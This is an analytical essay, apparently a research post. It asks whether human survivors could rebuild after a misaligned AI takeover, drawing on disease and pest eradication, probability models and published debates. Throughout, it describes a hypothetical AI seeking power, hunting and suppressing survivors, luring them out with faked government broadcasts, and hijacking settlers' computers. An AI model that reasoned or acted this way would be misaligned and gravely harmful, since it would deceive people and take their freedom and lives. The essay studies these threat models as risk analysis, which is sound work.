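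Health workers could track smallpox by its rash, but about 95% of polio infections cause no symptoms or only general ones such as fever, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). For polio, they instead test environmental samples for the virus and vaccinate people in the area wherever they find it. This is less efficient, but by 2019 it had eradicated two of the three strains. The campaign against yaws, a bacterial skin disease, did worse. Researchers carried out blood surveys only late in the campaign, and immediately found so many hidden infections that eradication was impossible, according to a history of eradication programmes from the US health agency CDC.

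A few families growing vegetables in a forest might be as hard to find as a polio infection without symptoms. A steelworks or a power station would be much easier to detect, along with the roads, mines and radio traffic it needs. An adversary fairly poor at searching might therefore miss many survivors but still notice any group that had begun to recover.

*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes how hunters in helicopters shot more than 55,000 wild goats on Isabela Island. When few goats were left, the team released over 700 others wearing radio collars. Because goats seek company, the collared animals led the hunters to wild ones, and they shot another 3,439 that way. Human survivors would need company too, if only to avoid inbreeding and share skills. Rodriguez expects roads and abandoned cities to bring scattered bands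 together, and an adversary could watch those places.

### Defending against an opponent

If the threat can adapt, survivors also need a different kind of defence. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a limited budget among several sites against random threats and against a hostile actor. Defenders should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when they face a hostile actor.

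In an invented example, a strike would kill 100 people in settlement A or 80 in settlement B if neither had any protection. Planners have ten units of protection to divide between them, and each unit saves eight people in A or four in B.

| Units of protection | Deaths from a strike on A | Deaths from a strike on B | Average if chance picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in A | 20 | 80 | 50 |
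| Five in each | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the danger is a storm equally likely to hit either place, the planners should put all the protection into A. An opponent that could see this would attack B and kill 80 people, so planners facing an opponent should divide the protection equally. After a nuclear war, it would make sense to gather seed, fuel and engineers in New Zealand or wherever else farming was still possible. If an AI had caused the disaster and survived it, gathering them there would show the AI where to strike.

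An opponent may also learn things the defenders do not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two possible plans. Everyone believes that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Since B looks more likely to succeed, a conventional risk analysis would have them defend only against B.

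But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. The attacker uses B if it will work, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise switches to A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 from plan B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 from plan A, a total of 576,000. The conventional analysis is wrong because it bases the attacker's choice on what the defenders know.

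A prediction about an attacker can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who studies the defenders' ranking of five possible attacks and chooses the middle one, because the defenders will be ready for the most likely attacks and the least likely ones may not work. They also note that patient attackers, who wait until their chances are good, succeed more often. An AI that expected to last for centuries could wait until its chances were very good.

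Spreading defences works only if the attacker has limited means. If an AI could strike both settlements in the example, the planners would lose 100 people by concentrating protection on A and 120 by dividing it equally. An AI that controlled most of the world's industry might be able to do this. Spreading out would still help survivors if it made them harder to find, but it would no longer force the AI to choose between targets.

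Survivors may be able to influence an agent's decisions. Brown and Cox point out that defenders can sometimes deter an attacker, unlike an earthquake, by showing that an attack would fail. Survivors might also deceive an AI, bargain with it, or convince it that they were harmless. How well any of this worked would depend on what the AI wanted. If survivors convinced the AI that they were harmless by never building anything, they would stay alive but not recover.

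### A model of persistence

A birth–death model, which describes a population that gains and loses members at random, can show how an adversary's persistence affects recovery. This version is only an illustration with invented numbers. *N* settlements survive a takeover. Each founds new settlements at an average rate of *b* per year, and an adversary destroys each at an average rate of *d* per year.

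Let *q* be the probability that a settlement and all those descended from it eventually disappear. Either the adversary destroys the settlement before it founds another, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it founds another first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After a founding there are two settlements, and the chance that both lines disappear is *q*². So

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

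This rearranges to (*q* − 1)(*bq* − *d*) = 0, so *q* is 1 or *d*/*b*, and the smaller solution is the right one. The chance that all *N* lines disappear is therefore (*d*/*b*)^*N* if *d* is below *b*, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose ten settlements each start a new one every 50 years on average, so that *b* is 0.02. If *d* is 0.01, meaning that about 1% of settlements are destroyed each year, the chance that all are eventually lost is 0.1%. If *d* is 0.018, the chance is 35%, and if *d* doubles to 0.02, extinction is certain.

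A single blow does much less damage, even if far more violent. If it destroys nine of the ten settlements in a day, and the last one then faces only ordinary misfortunes, at a rate of 0.001 a year, the chance that its line dies out is 0.001/0.02, or 5%.

Certain loss can still take a long time. The chance that one settlement's line has ended within *t* years is *d*(1 − *x*)/(*b* − *dx*), where *x* is exp(−(*b* − *d*)*t*), or *bt*/(1 + *bt*) when *b* and *d* are equal. Raising this to the tenth power gives the chance that all ten lines have ended:

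| Rate of destruction, *d* | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.018 | 0.8% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 1.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 17% | over 99.9% | 100% |

If *d* is 0.02, an adversarial AI that broke down after a century would have failed about 98% of the time. How long the AI lasts can therefore matter as much as how destructive it is.

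The model assumes that the settlements' fates are independent, but an adversary that searches for settlements would make them much less independent. If it captured one settlement and found a map of the other nine, all ten might fall together. In the extreme case, the ten count as one settlement, and the chance of losing them all when *d* is 0.01 rises from 0.1% to 50%.

The assumption of constant rates could fail in either direction. An adversary might get better at finding people, or people might get better at hiding. People might also stop founding settlements if they learned that new ones attracted attacks. Goat eradication provides good evidence that the last few targets are the hardest to reach. Carrion and colleagues report that removing 79,579 goats from Santiago Island cost $6.1 million and took four and a half years, and that the last 1,000 goats accounted for $2 million of the cost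 and a year and a half of the time.

The adversary might instead be able to destroy a fixed number of settlements a year, however many there were. If it could destroy two, 100 settlements would exactly replace their losses, since each founds 0.02 a year. A much larger number of settlements would probably outgrow the adversary, and a much smaller number would probably disappear. If there is land for only so many settlements, all of them will eventually disappear even when *d* is below *b*, though this could take an extremely long time. The model also counts only whether settlements exist, so an adversary that destroyed every foundry but no settlements would have a *d* of zero and could still prevent recovery.

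### What happens when the pressure stops

Rat eradication campaigns show that persistence can matter. In 2011 conservationists dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on Henderson Island in the South Pacific, hundreds of pellets for each rat when less than one was enough to kill. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, estimate from genetic evidence that only about 60 to 80 rats survived. Staff on the island saw none for three months, and the island was too remote and overgrown to keep checking all of it. Rat numbers later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. On Ilha do Meio in Brazil, a team kept monitoring the rats and adjusting its methods, and eradicated them within five months, according to *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*. Persistence is not always necessary, since many islands have lost their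 rats after a single well-planned operation. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, count 545 successful rat eradications and 74 failures, but also 135 cases in which rats came back from elsewhere.

Malaria can return when an effective control campaign weakens. India had an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century and about 100,000 in 1965. American funding for insecticide then ended, and by 1976 there were six million. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, 68 of which earlier researchers had blamed at least partly on weaker control programmes. Few of those researchers supported their explanations with detailed analysis, but the pattern is what one would expect if control had only held the disease below its natural level. *Resurgent and delayed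 malaria* adds that the disease may not return if a campaign has made lasting changes, such as reducing the mosquitoes that spread it. Similarly, an AI might do such lasting damage that people could not rebuild even after it had gone.

Henderson and Klepac note that four eradication campaigns, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, failed before the one against smallpox succeeded. Smallpox was an unusually easy target because the vaccine was cheap and stayed effective in the heat. Human survivors would be harder to eradicate than rats or goats in one respect, because they would know that something was hunting them and could plan how to avoid it. But lack of money was the most common reason malaria programmes weakened, and an AI that ran the world's economy would be less likely to run short.

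## Why would a misaligned AI keep survivors from rebuilding, and what would that take?

An AI in control of the world would need a reason to put effort into stopping human survivors from rebuilding. People clear rats from islands to save seabirds, and they eradicated smallpox because it killed millions. The reason usually given for an AI is that survivors could become a threat. Even if it had no such motive, its expanding industry might still take the land, energy and materials survivors needed.

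### Suppressing a possible rival

The case for deliberate suppression starts from instrumental convergence, an idea developed by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and later by Bostrom. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else, as most people pursue money. Agents with very different final goals may share many instrumental ones. For example, being switched off would hinder both an AI built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes five instrumental goals from Bostrom's list: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

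An agent may also have a reason to control things it cannot use. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. The ramps were of no direct use to the hiders, but seekers could use them to get over walls. The environment was very simple, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning the agents did. Still, a ruling AI might have a similar reason to keep a chip factory out of human hands, since people could use it against the AI.

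Survivors with farms and rifles would be little danger to an AI that had already defeated the world's armies, so the argument that it would stop them from rebuilding rests on the claim that they might build a rival AI. AISafety.info makes this claim, as does Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *But why would the AI kill us?* MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals for good would probably take it.

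The reasoning has conditions. Carlsmith applies it only to systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining or losing power would do for those plans, and have objectives that are wrong in some way. To suppress survivors, an AI would also need goals that reach far enough ahead for a future rival to matter, and the survivors would have to be capable of producing one. Finally, suppression must cost less than it saves. Let *p* be the probability that survivors, left alone, would eventually build a rival. Let *L* be the share of everything the AI values that it would lose to that rival, and *k* the cost of suppression, measured in the same way. If suppression would remove the threat completely, it pays when

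*p* × *L* > *k*.

If *p* is one in a million and *L* is a tenth, the expected loss is one part in ten million. Suppression that used up one part in a billion would still be worthwhile, because the expected loss is a hundred times larger. The inequality ignores any concern the AI might have for people.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this kind of reasoning can establish that a catastrophe would follow. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may not pursue power even if it would be useful, and that an agent can pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also thinks that today's language models understand morality too well to pursue a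 badly worded goal regardless of the harm. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested.

Thorstad's objection is a serious challenge to predictions of an AI takeover, but it has less force if a takeover has already happened. An AI that seized the world against people's will has already taken a drastic step, and stopping the survivors from making chips would be a much smaller one. The objection is stronger if the AI gained power gradually, as people handed over one decision after another, because such an AI may never have done anything so drastic.

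Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict less than people hope. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including gambles between results. If position B offers everything that position A offers and more, B's best option is at least as good as A's, whatever the agent's goals. But most actions open some possibilities and close others. Destroying a human civilisation, for example, would end any chance of trading with it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

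The prediction is much more reliable for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that position would be attractive for almost any goal. An AI that had just won control of the world would be close to absolute power, and a rival superintelligence could take that power away. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others. Friends who all defer to one another about pizza toppings can each have complete power over the order. This stops working once they want different things and won't give way, and survivors who wanted their world back probably wouldn't give way to the AI.

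### Displacement by industry

An AI might decide that survivors on remote islands were no threat, at least until they started to rebuild. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from AISafety.info, accepts this possibility but argues that the side effects of the AI's other activities would still reach them. A superintelligence in control of the world could keep doubling its industry, far faster than human economies grow, until it approached the limits of the solar system's matter and energy. Long before then, waste heat might make the Earth too hot for people. Or the AI might cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero, because computing is more efficient in the cold.

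Waste heat from a growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable after its energy use had doubled relatively few times. Human industry uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After six doublings, industry running on nuclear power would release enough heat to warm the planet about as strongly as human activity has so far. After thirteen, it would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the sun, and the surface would eventually become at least 50 °C hotter. If industry doubled every year, it would reach that level in 13 years. MIRI thinks that self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. An AI that ran on the sunlight already reaching the ground would add much less heat, but it would need the land where that sunlight falls.

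Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use the Earth's resources if they were worth more than the effort of collecting them, even though space has far more energy and material, because it could use both. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if no machine ever landed on it.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) puts it at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over, with industrial expansion accounting for 15 percentage points. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, on average. These estimates are lower largely because sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less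 than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern for humans might be enough.

But an AI could keep people alive without leaving the Earth in a state where they can rebuild. Greenblatt notes that an AI slightly concerned about humans might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans in a shelter. The survivors would have no land, fuel or ore of their own and would depend on the AI for air.

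People might also fight rather than go into a shelter. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt that people who saw the oceans about to boil would mount a desperate resistance. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them as a threat. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or nearly total ones, and gives a 29% chance to an outcome in which everybody dies or a tiny remnant lives in zoo-like conditions. Extinction and the zoo can be counted together here because neither allows recovery. If Levin is right, an AI that began with no interest in survivors could gain a reason to suppress them once its building work drove them to fight.

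### Blocking recovery without killing everyone

An AI can block recovery without reaching every group of people that could sustain itself, as it would have to do to cause extinction directly. It only has to stop a few activities that a modern civilisation cannot do without. It could leave villagers to farm, raise children and build windmills, and intervene only when somebody began to make advanced chips, build a large power plant or raise an army. The villagers might live like this for thousands of years and hardly ever encounter the AI.

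Preventing recovery would take some vigilance. Suppose a group needs 20 years to build a chip industry, and the AI has a 20% chance of noticing the work in any one year. The chance that the effort escapes notice is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2%. But if survivors made 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 69%. If the AI had a 50% chance of noticing each year, that chance would fall to about 0.01%. So the AI would have to be fairly good at noticing factories for as long as people kept trying to build them. It would also have some room for error, because it could still destroy a factory it discovered after the first chips were made.

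People have used the same distinction to argue that a takeover need not kill everyone. In the comments on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from them below one in a billion. Another commenter added that several superintelligent AI police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive.

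Soares had already argued that killing people sounded much easier than building a monitoring system that would keep working while clever humans tried to subvert it. In the exchange, Soares agreed that it would be wrong to warn that humanity will die if one actually expected humanity to be "shackled forever to a low tech level", though Soares thought this outcome unlikely. The other participant replied that it would take little to avoid even the low level of technology.

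In a similar online discussion, one participant argued that an AI could neutralise humanity's computing without killing anyone. Another thought that a worldwide ban on computers, or a special AI to oversee the Earth, sounded more complicated than eradicating humanity. Someone replied that the AI might not need a ban, because with vastly more computing power it could easily defeat anything humans managed to train.

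If Christiano's side is right, many more people live, but their survival would not be recovery. People without advanced chips would lack today's technology. People whom the AI police kept rich and comfortable might have all of it, but they would not govern themselves, because the police could block any step toward independence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts humanity as defeated if all of us are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and both of these futures are forms of containment.

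It is harder to argue that an AI would block recovery if it never interfered because it was certain to win any fight. People might then rebuild their cities, make their own computers and run their own affairs. It would be odd to deny that they had recovered, even though they would still have lost any influence over most of the future. Confidence in the AI's strength can therefore weaken the argument that it would block recovery, while strengthening the argument that it would permanently disempower people.

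### Is the threat worth the trouble?

Given Christiano's figures, survivors might be too weak for an AI to bother suppressing. This is least plausible just after the takeover, when the AI may still depend on a limited number of machines and survivors may still have engineers, weapons and working computers. Greenblatt thinks that an AI without complete dominance might noticeably improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people. An AI would therefore have the most reason to suppress survivors in this early period, when it is least able to do so.

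Later the threat from survivors shrinks, but so does the share of the AI's resources needed to remove it. Both sides of the inequality above become tiny, and knowing that the survivors are weak isn't enough to tell which is larger. Christiano concludes that even a very slight preference about humans, for or against, would then decide what happened to them. That seems right about whether they live, but it is less reassuring about recovery, because an AI that slightly preferred people to be alive might also slightly prefer them to be unable to build a rival.

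Monitoring survivors seems to require little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If watching each of a million survivors took the same amount of power, the total would be 100 megawatts, a fraction of what one large power station produces. Soares raises the problem of reliability, since the watchers would have to deal with people who studied them for generations. An AI that found reliable monitoring too resource-intensive could kill the survivors or accept the risk of a rival. The survivors would be free to rebuild only if it accepted that risk.

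### Several AIs, or one that wants little

There may be no single AI in charge. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that a superintelligence might have to defeat other agents that did not want anyone to take over, including billions of people and perhaps billions of competent AI systems. Humans might be able to align those systems imperfectly but well enough to prevent large-scale collusion. Tarsney likewise finds that the usefulness of power predicts little among many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

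These are good reasons to think a takeover might fail, but if AIs do take over together, the balance of power among them may do little for humans. Cold Takes replies that if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, what matters is how their combined numbers and resources compare with humanity's. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post compared this to colonialism, in which the European powers constantly fought one another but still conquered other peoples.

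Colonial history also has exceptions. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their empires. Survivors might hold a similar position between two AIs, or one AI might arm them against another. Recovery would still require at least one AI to gain from a stronger humanity and be able to protect it for a long time. Competition could just as easily make matters worse. Greenblatt points out that AIs in an industrial race might be unable to delay even briefly for the sake of humans, and that rapid growth would happen even if only some of them wanted it, unless the others stopped it. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

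A misaligned AI with modest goals probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns, but doesn't seek control of the world. If a more capable AI with modest goals had somehow taken over, it might still find suppressing survivors worthwhile because doing so would be so easy. As Carlsmith says of human ambition, few people find it worthwhile to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

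Modest goals can make an agent more defensive. Tarsney observes that an agent satisfied with most outcomes will especially want the power to protect itself against the few really bad ones, and a hostile superintelligence might well be one of them. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might not want fast industrial growth, perhaps because they dislike change. Such AIs would be less likely to cover the Earth in factories, but those that dislike change might also object to survivors industrializing again.

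Goals that concern only the near future are more promising for survivors. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with humans. Impatience would also affect how it treated survivors after a takeover. Suppose an AI gives each year 1% less weight than the year before. Rodriguez's rough upper limit for regaining today's technology is 2,000 years. A rival that survivors might build then would count for about two billionths as much as one they could build today, so the AI would have almost no reason to do anything about them. But a rival ten years away would count for 90% as much, so the same AI might ignore the survivors' villages for nearly two millennia and then destroy their first chip plant. Only an AI that cared about no more than the next few weeks or months would be likely to act too late to stop a rival.

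## Could people in refuges or remote places outlast the AI?

An AI trying to stop survivors from rebuilding would have to find them first. Some might be in a bunker, aboard a submarine or deep in a forest that outsiders rarely enter. If they survived until the AI broke down, their descendants could rebuild, however long that took.

### The case for building refuges

A refuge is a place designed or suited to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can rebuild. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) examines the idea through earlier proposals by Robin Hanson (2008), Jason Matheny (2007) and Karim Jebari (2015).

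Hanson, an economist, argued that a disaster might leave a population very close to the minimum needed to survive, in which case a small group in a well-stocked shelter could prevent extinction. Matheny cited Hanson's suggestion that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, and added that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas and Polynesia. Matheny accepted that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but thought this a small setback compared with extinction. If their population grew by a steady 0.5% a year, it would reach eight billion after about 3,600 years.

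Engineers who cannot foresee every accident put barriers between the parts of a system, as shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments. Jebari argues that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges, staffed at all times, would protect humanity in the same way, and might work even against a disaster nobody had thought of.

Hanson also suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful. A hundred people could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and they would have no use for what their books explained.

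Beckstead grants that the cost per life saved by refuges would be unimpressive, and that they would appeal to people who, like Parfit, care a great deal about the generations who could follow.

### Beckstead's three conditions

Building a refuge is, for Beckstead, a bet that three things will all turn out to be true:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover, when people outside could not have managed without them.

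Disasters that meet both of the last two conditions are hard to find. One severe enough to leave nobody outside a refuge who could rebuild will often reach the people inside too, while a milder one leaves many survivors elsewhere who could rebuild. Beckstead calls these cases "overkill" and "underkill", and sorts the rest by what a refuge might contribute.

| Type of disaster | Examples | What a refuge might add |
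|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Very little, since the people inside would probably die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, since enough people survive outside |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Little, since the damage would not pass |
| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, bombs designed for long-lasting fallout | Sole survivors, though Beckstead thinks this very doubtful |
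| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A hidden food store that hungry crowds could not take |
| Social collapse | An exceptionally bad pandemic or war | A group with food, tools and skills already in one place |

A new refuge would also have to improve on existing ones, most of which weren't built for this purpose. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, which at the time of Beckstead's review had room for its whole population and a million more people. American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Over 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples know how to survive without modern technology. Beckstead finds it hard to see how most disasters that a refuge could help with would kill all of these people.

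These accidental refuges have defects. Submarine crews were almost entirely male in 2015, and the American government originally built its bunker at Mount Weather for men only. Officials might not reach a bunker in time if missiles were already on their way. Isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, because its first appearance may have depended on an unusual culture of science and manufacturing. Beckstead takes this idea from the historian Joel Mokyr, and thinks it may be the best argument for refuges in a very deadly pandemic. But he says even survivors familiar with that culture might fail to rebuild.

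Beckstead discusses AI in only a couple of sentences. He groups runaway AI with alien invaders as very powerful hostile forces that "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This assumes that the AI would be highly capable. The assumption seems reasonable for a superintelligence that controls the world's industry, but an AI that had just won a war, with damaged factories and few machines, might find it very difficult to destroy the survivors.

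Not every takeover looks like overkill, either. A takeover that killed few people would be more like the rise of a totalitarian regime than an alien invasion. Beckstead leaves totalitarian regimes out of the analysis, partly because refuges would do little to reduce the harm. People could enter a refuge and later leave it, but the AI would still be in charge.

### What a searching adversary does to a refuge

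Isolation works best against dangers that spread by contact. Beckstead thinks it would take a special effort for a pandemic to reach every uncontacted people, such as a madman spraying them from a crop-duster. A hostile AI with aircraft could make that effort. It might not need an unusual disease, because many of these peoples have little resistance to infections that are common elsewhere. Outsiders know roughly where these groups live, which is how an advocacy organisation can count them, and most are still there because governments and neighbours have chosen to leave them alone.

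People could try to keep a purpose-built refuge secret, but workers would have to dig it, equip it and deliver the food. If 100 contractors and staff each had an independent 1% chance of leaving a record that the AI could find, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. During the Cold War, the American government secretly built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. A journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, which ended its value as a hiding place. An AI that had taken over the world's computers could compare planning applications, bank transfers and old satellite images far more thoroughly than a journalist could.

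A greater difficulty is how long people can stay in a refuge. Swiss bunkers hold about four and a half months of food, and few shelters of any kind hold more than a year's supply, although one American company advertises models that last up to five years. That may be enough to get through the worst of a pandemic. But if an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any given year, the chance of it breaking down within five years would be about 0.5%. The AI would not have to look for the refuge, because the people inside would have to come out when their supplies ran out.

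People in a refuge could try to grow their own food underground, but this would make them easier to detect. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops turned 1% of the electricity into food, a refuge for 100 people would use a megawatt, almost all of which would end up as heat. Builders might disguise the heat by releasing it into a large river or choosing a site among hot springs. People who farmed in the open would need no lamps, but their fields would be visible from the air.

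People in a refuge would also struggle to know when to leave. After a nuclear war, they could measure the radiation outside, but an AI might be silent for 50 years either because it had failed or because it had no reason to transmit on a frequency they could hear. To draw people out, it could broadcast a convincing fake message from a human government. They could send a scout to check, but the scout might lead the AI back to the refuge.

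Building many refuges helps less than one might expect. The earlier birth–death model asked whether settlements could multiply faster than an adversary destroyed them. Refuges that stay hidden and found no new ones have a different problem, since at least one has to last longer than the AI. Suppose the AI has a small chance *m* of ending in any year, and each refuge has a small chance *h* of being lost. A single refuge outlasts the AI with probability

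*m* / (*m* + *h*).

If there are *k* refuges left, the probability that another falls before the AI ends is *kh* / (*kh* + *m*). Multiplying these probabilities together, from *k* = *n* down to *k* = 1, gives the chance that the AI outlasts all *n* refuges. With an invented *h* of 1% a year, the chance that at least one refuge outlasts the AI is:

| Number of refuges | AI has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
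|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 25% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% | 5% |

All the refuges face the same AI, so if it lasts for many thousands of years, it will probably outlast all of them. That is why going from ten refuges to a hundred raises the chance that at least one outlasts the AI only from 25% to 40% in the middle column. Making each refuge harder to find would help more. If *h* fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chance with ten refuges would rise from 25% to 91%.

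These figures overstate the refuges' chances, because they are calculated as if each refuge would be lost independently. An AI that learned how one refuge disposed of its heat could look for the same pattern everywhere. Refuges of very different kinds, built by people who had never met, would be safer than a hundred copies of one design.

### Settlements on the Moon or Mars

A self-sufficient settlement on another world would be excellent protection against most of the disasters in Beckstead's table. An asteroid that hit the Earth would not affect Mars, and a journey of six months or more would act as a quarantine. A bunker under a mountain cannot be that isolated, though Matheny thought that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective.

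An AI could reach settlers on the Moon or Mars in ways that an asteroid or a virus cannot. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Settlers would depend on computers to run their air, water and power, and the AI might be able to take over those computers by radio. The settlers could guard against this by cutting off contact and using only machines they had built and checked themselves. They would still be at risk from spacecraft, which an AI in control of Earth's industry could send at any time.

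Settlers on Mars would have fewer ways to escape than people on Earth. A family driven out of a village can live in the woods for a while, but nobody on Mars can survive for more than a few minutes without working equipment. Hiding would also be harder, because Mars has no forests and a warm, lit settlement would stand out on a cold, empty planet.

An AI that went into space for resources might leave people in a remote valley alone, but it would be bad for settlers on the Moon or Mars, because the ground they lived on would be among the resources it wanted.

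Leaving the solar system would give people more time. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would be one light-year away after 100 years. If a pursuer then set out at 10% of the speed of light, it would catch the ship in about 11 years. The AI would have to know about the ship and think it worth chasing, which it might, because the crew could eventually found a civilisation that became a serious rival. Nobody can yet build such a ship, so it is no help against a takeover in the next few decades.

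A large, independent society on Mars, with its own industry and defences, would be much stronger than a refuge, and might be able to deter an attack or retake the Earth. But it would be a second civilisation that the AI had failed to defeat, so the takeover would not have been complete.

### Would killing everyone be too difficult?

Many forecasters dispute Beckstead's assumption that an AI could easily destroy the survivors. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 people. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting events over a year or two, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or extreme risks in general. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time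 to award prizes for them, so the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar collected the tournament teams' arguments about AI. Several teams thought it would be extremely difficult to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, which the tournament counted as extinction. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. Another thought even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village. A third compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate them because they don't threaten it. Under the tournament's deadline, the AI would also have to do this within 78 years, while people used their ingenuity to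 stay alive.

The forecasts reflect this argument to some extent. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and the chance of extinction. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The nuclear forecasts come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the engineered pathogen forecasts come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. All are medians for the period to 2100.

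| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

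Both groups apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 people alive. But the superforecasters' figures imply that an AI catastrophe is almost ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one, and about 14 times as likely as one caused by an engineered pathogen. This would fit the view that an agent that keeps going is harder to survive than a war. The biorisk experts are an exception. Their figures imply that a larger share of pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction than the AI experts' figures imply for AI catastrophes, but only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

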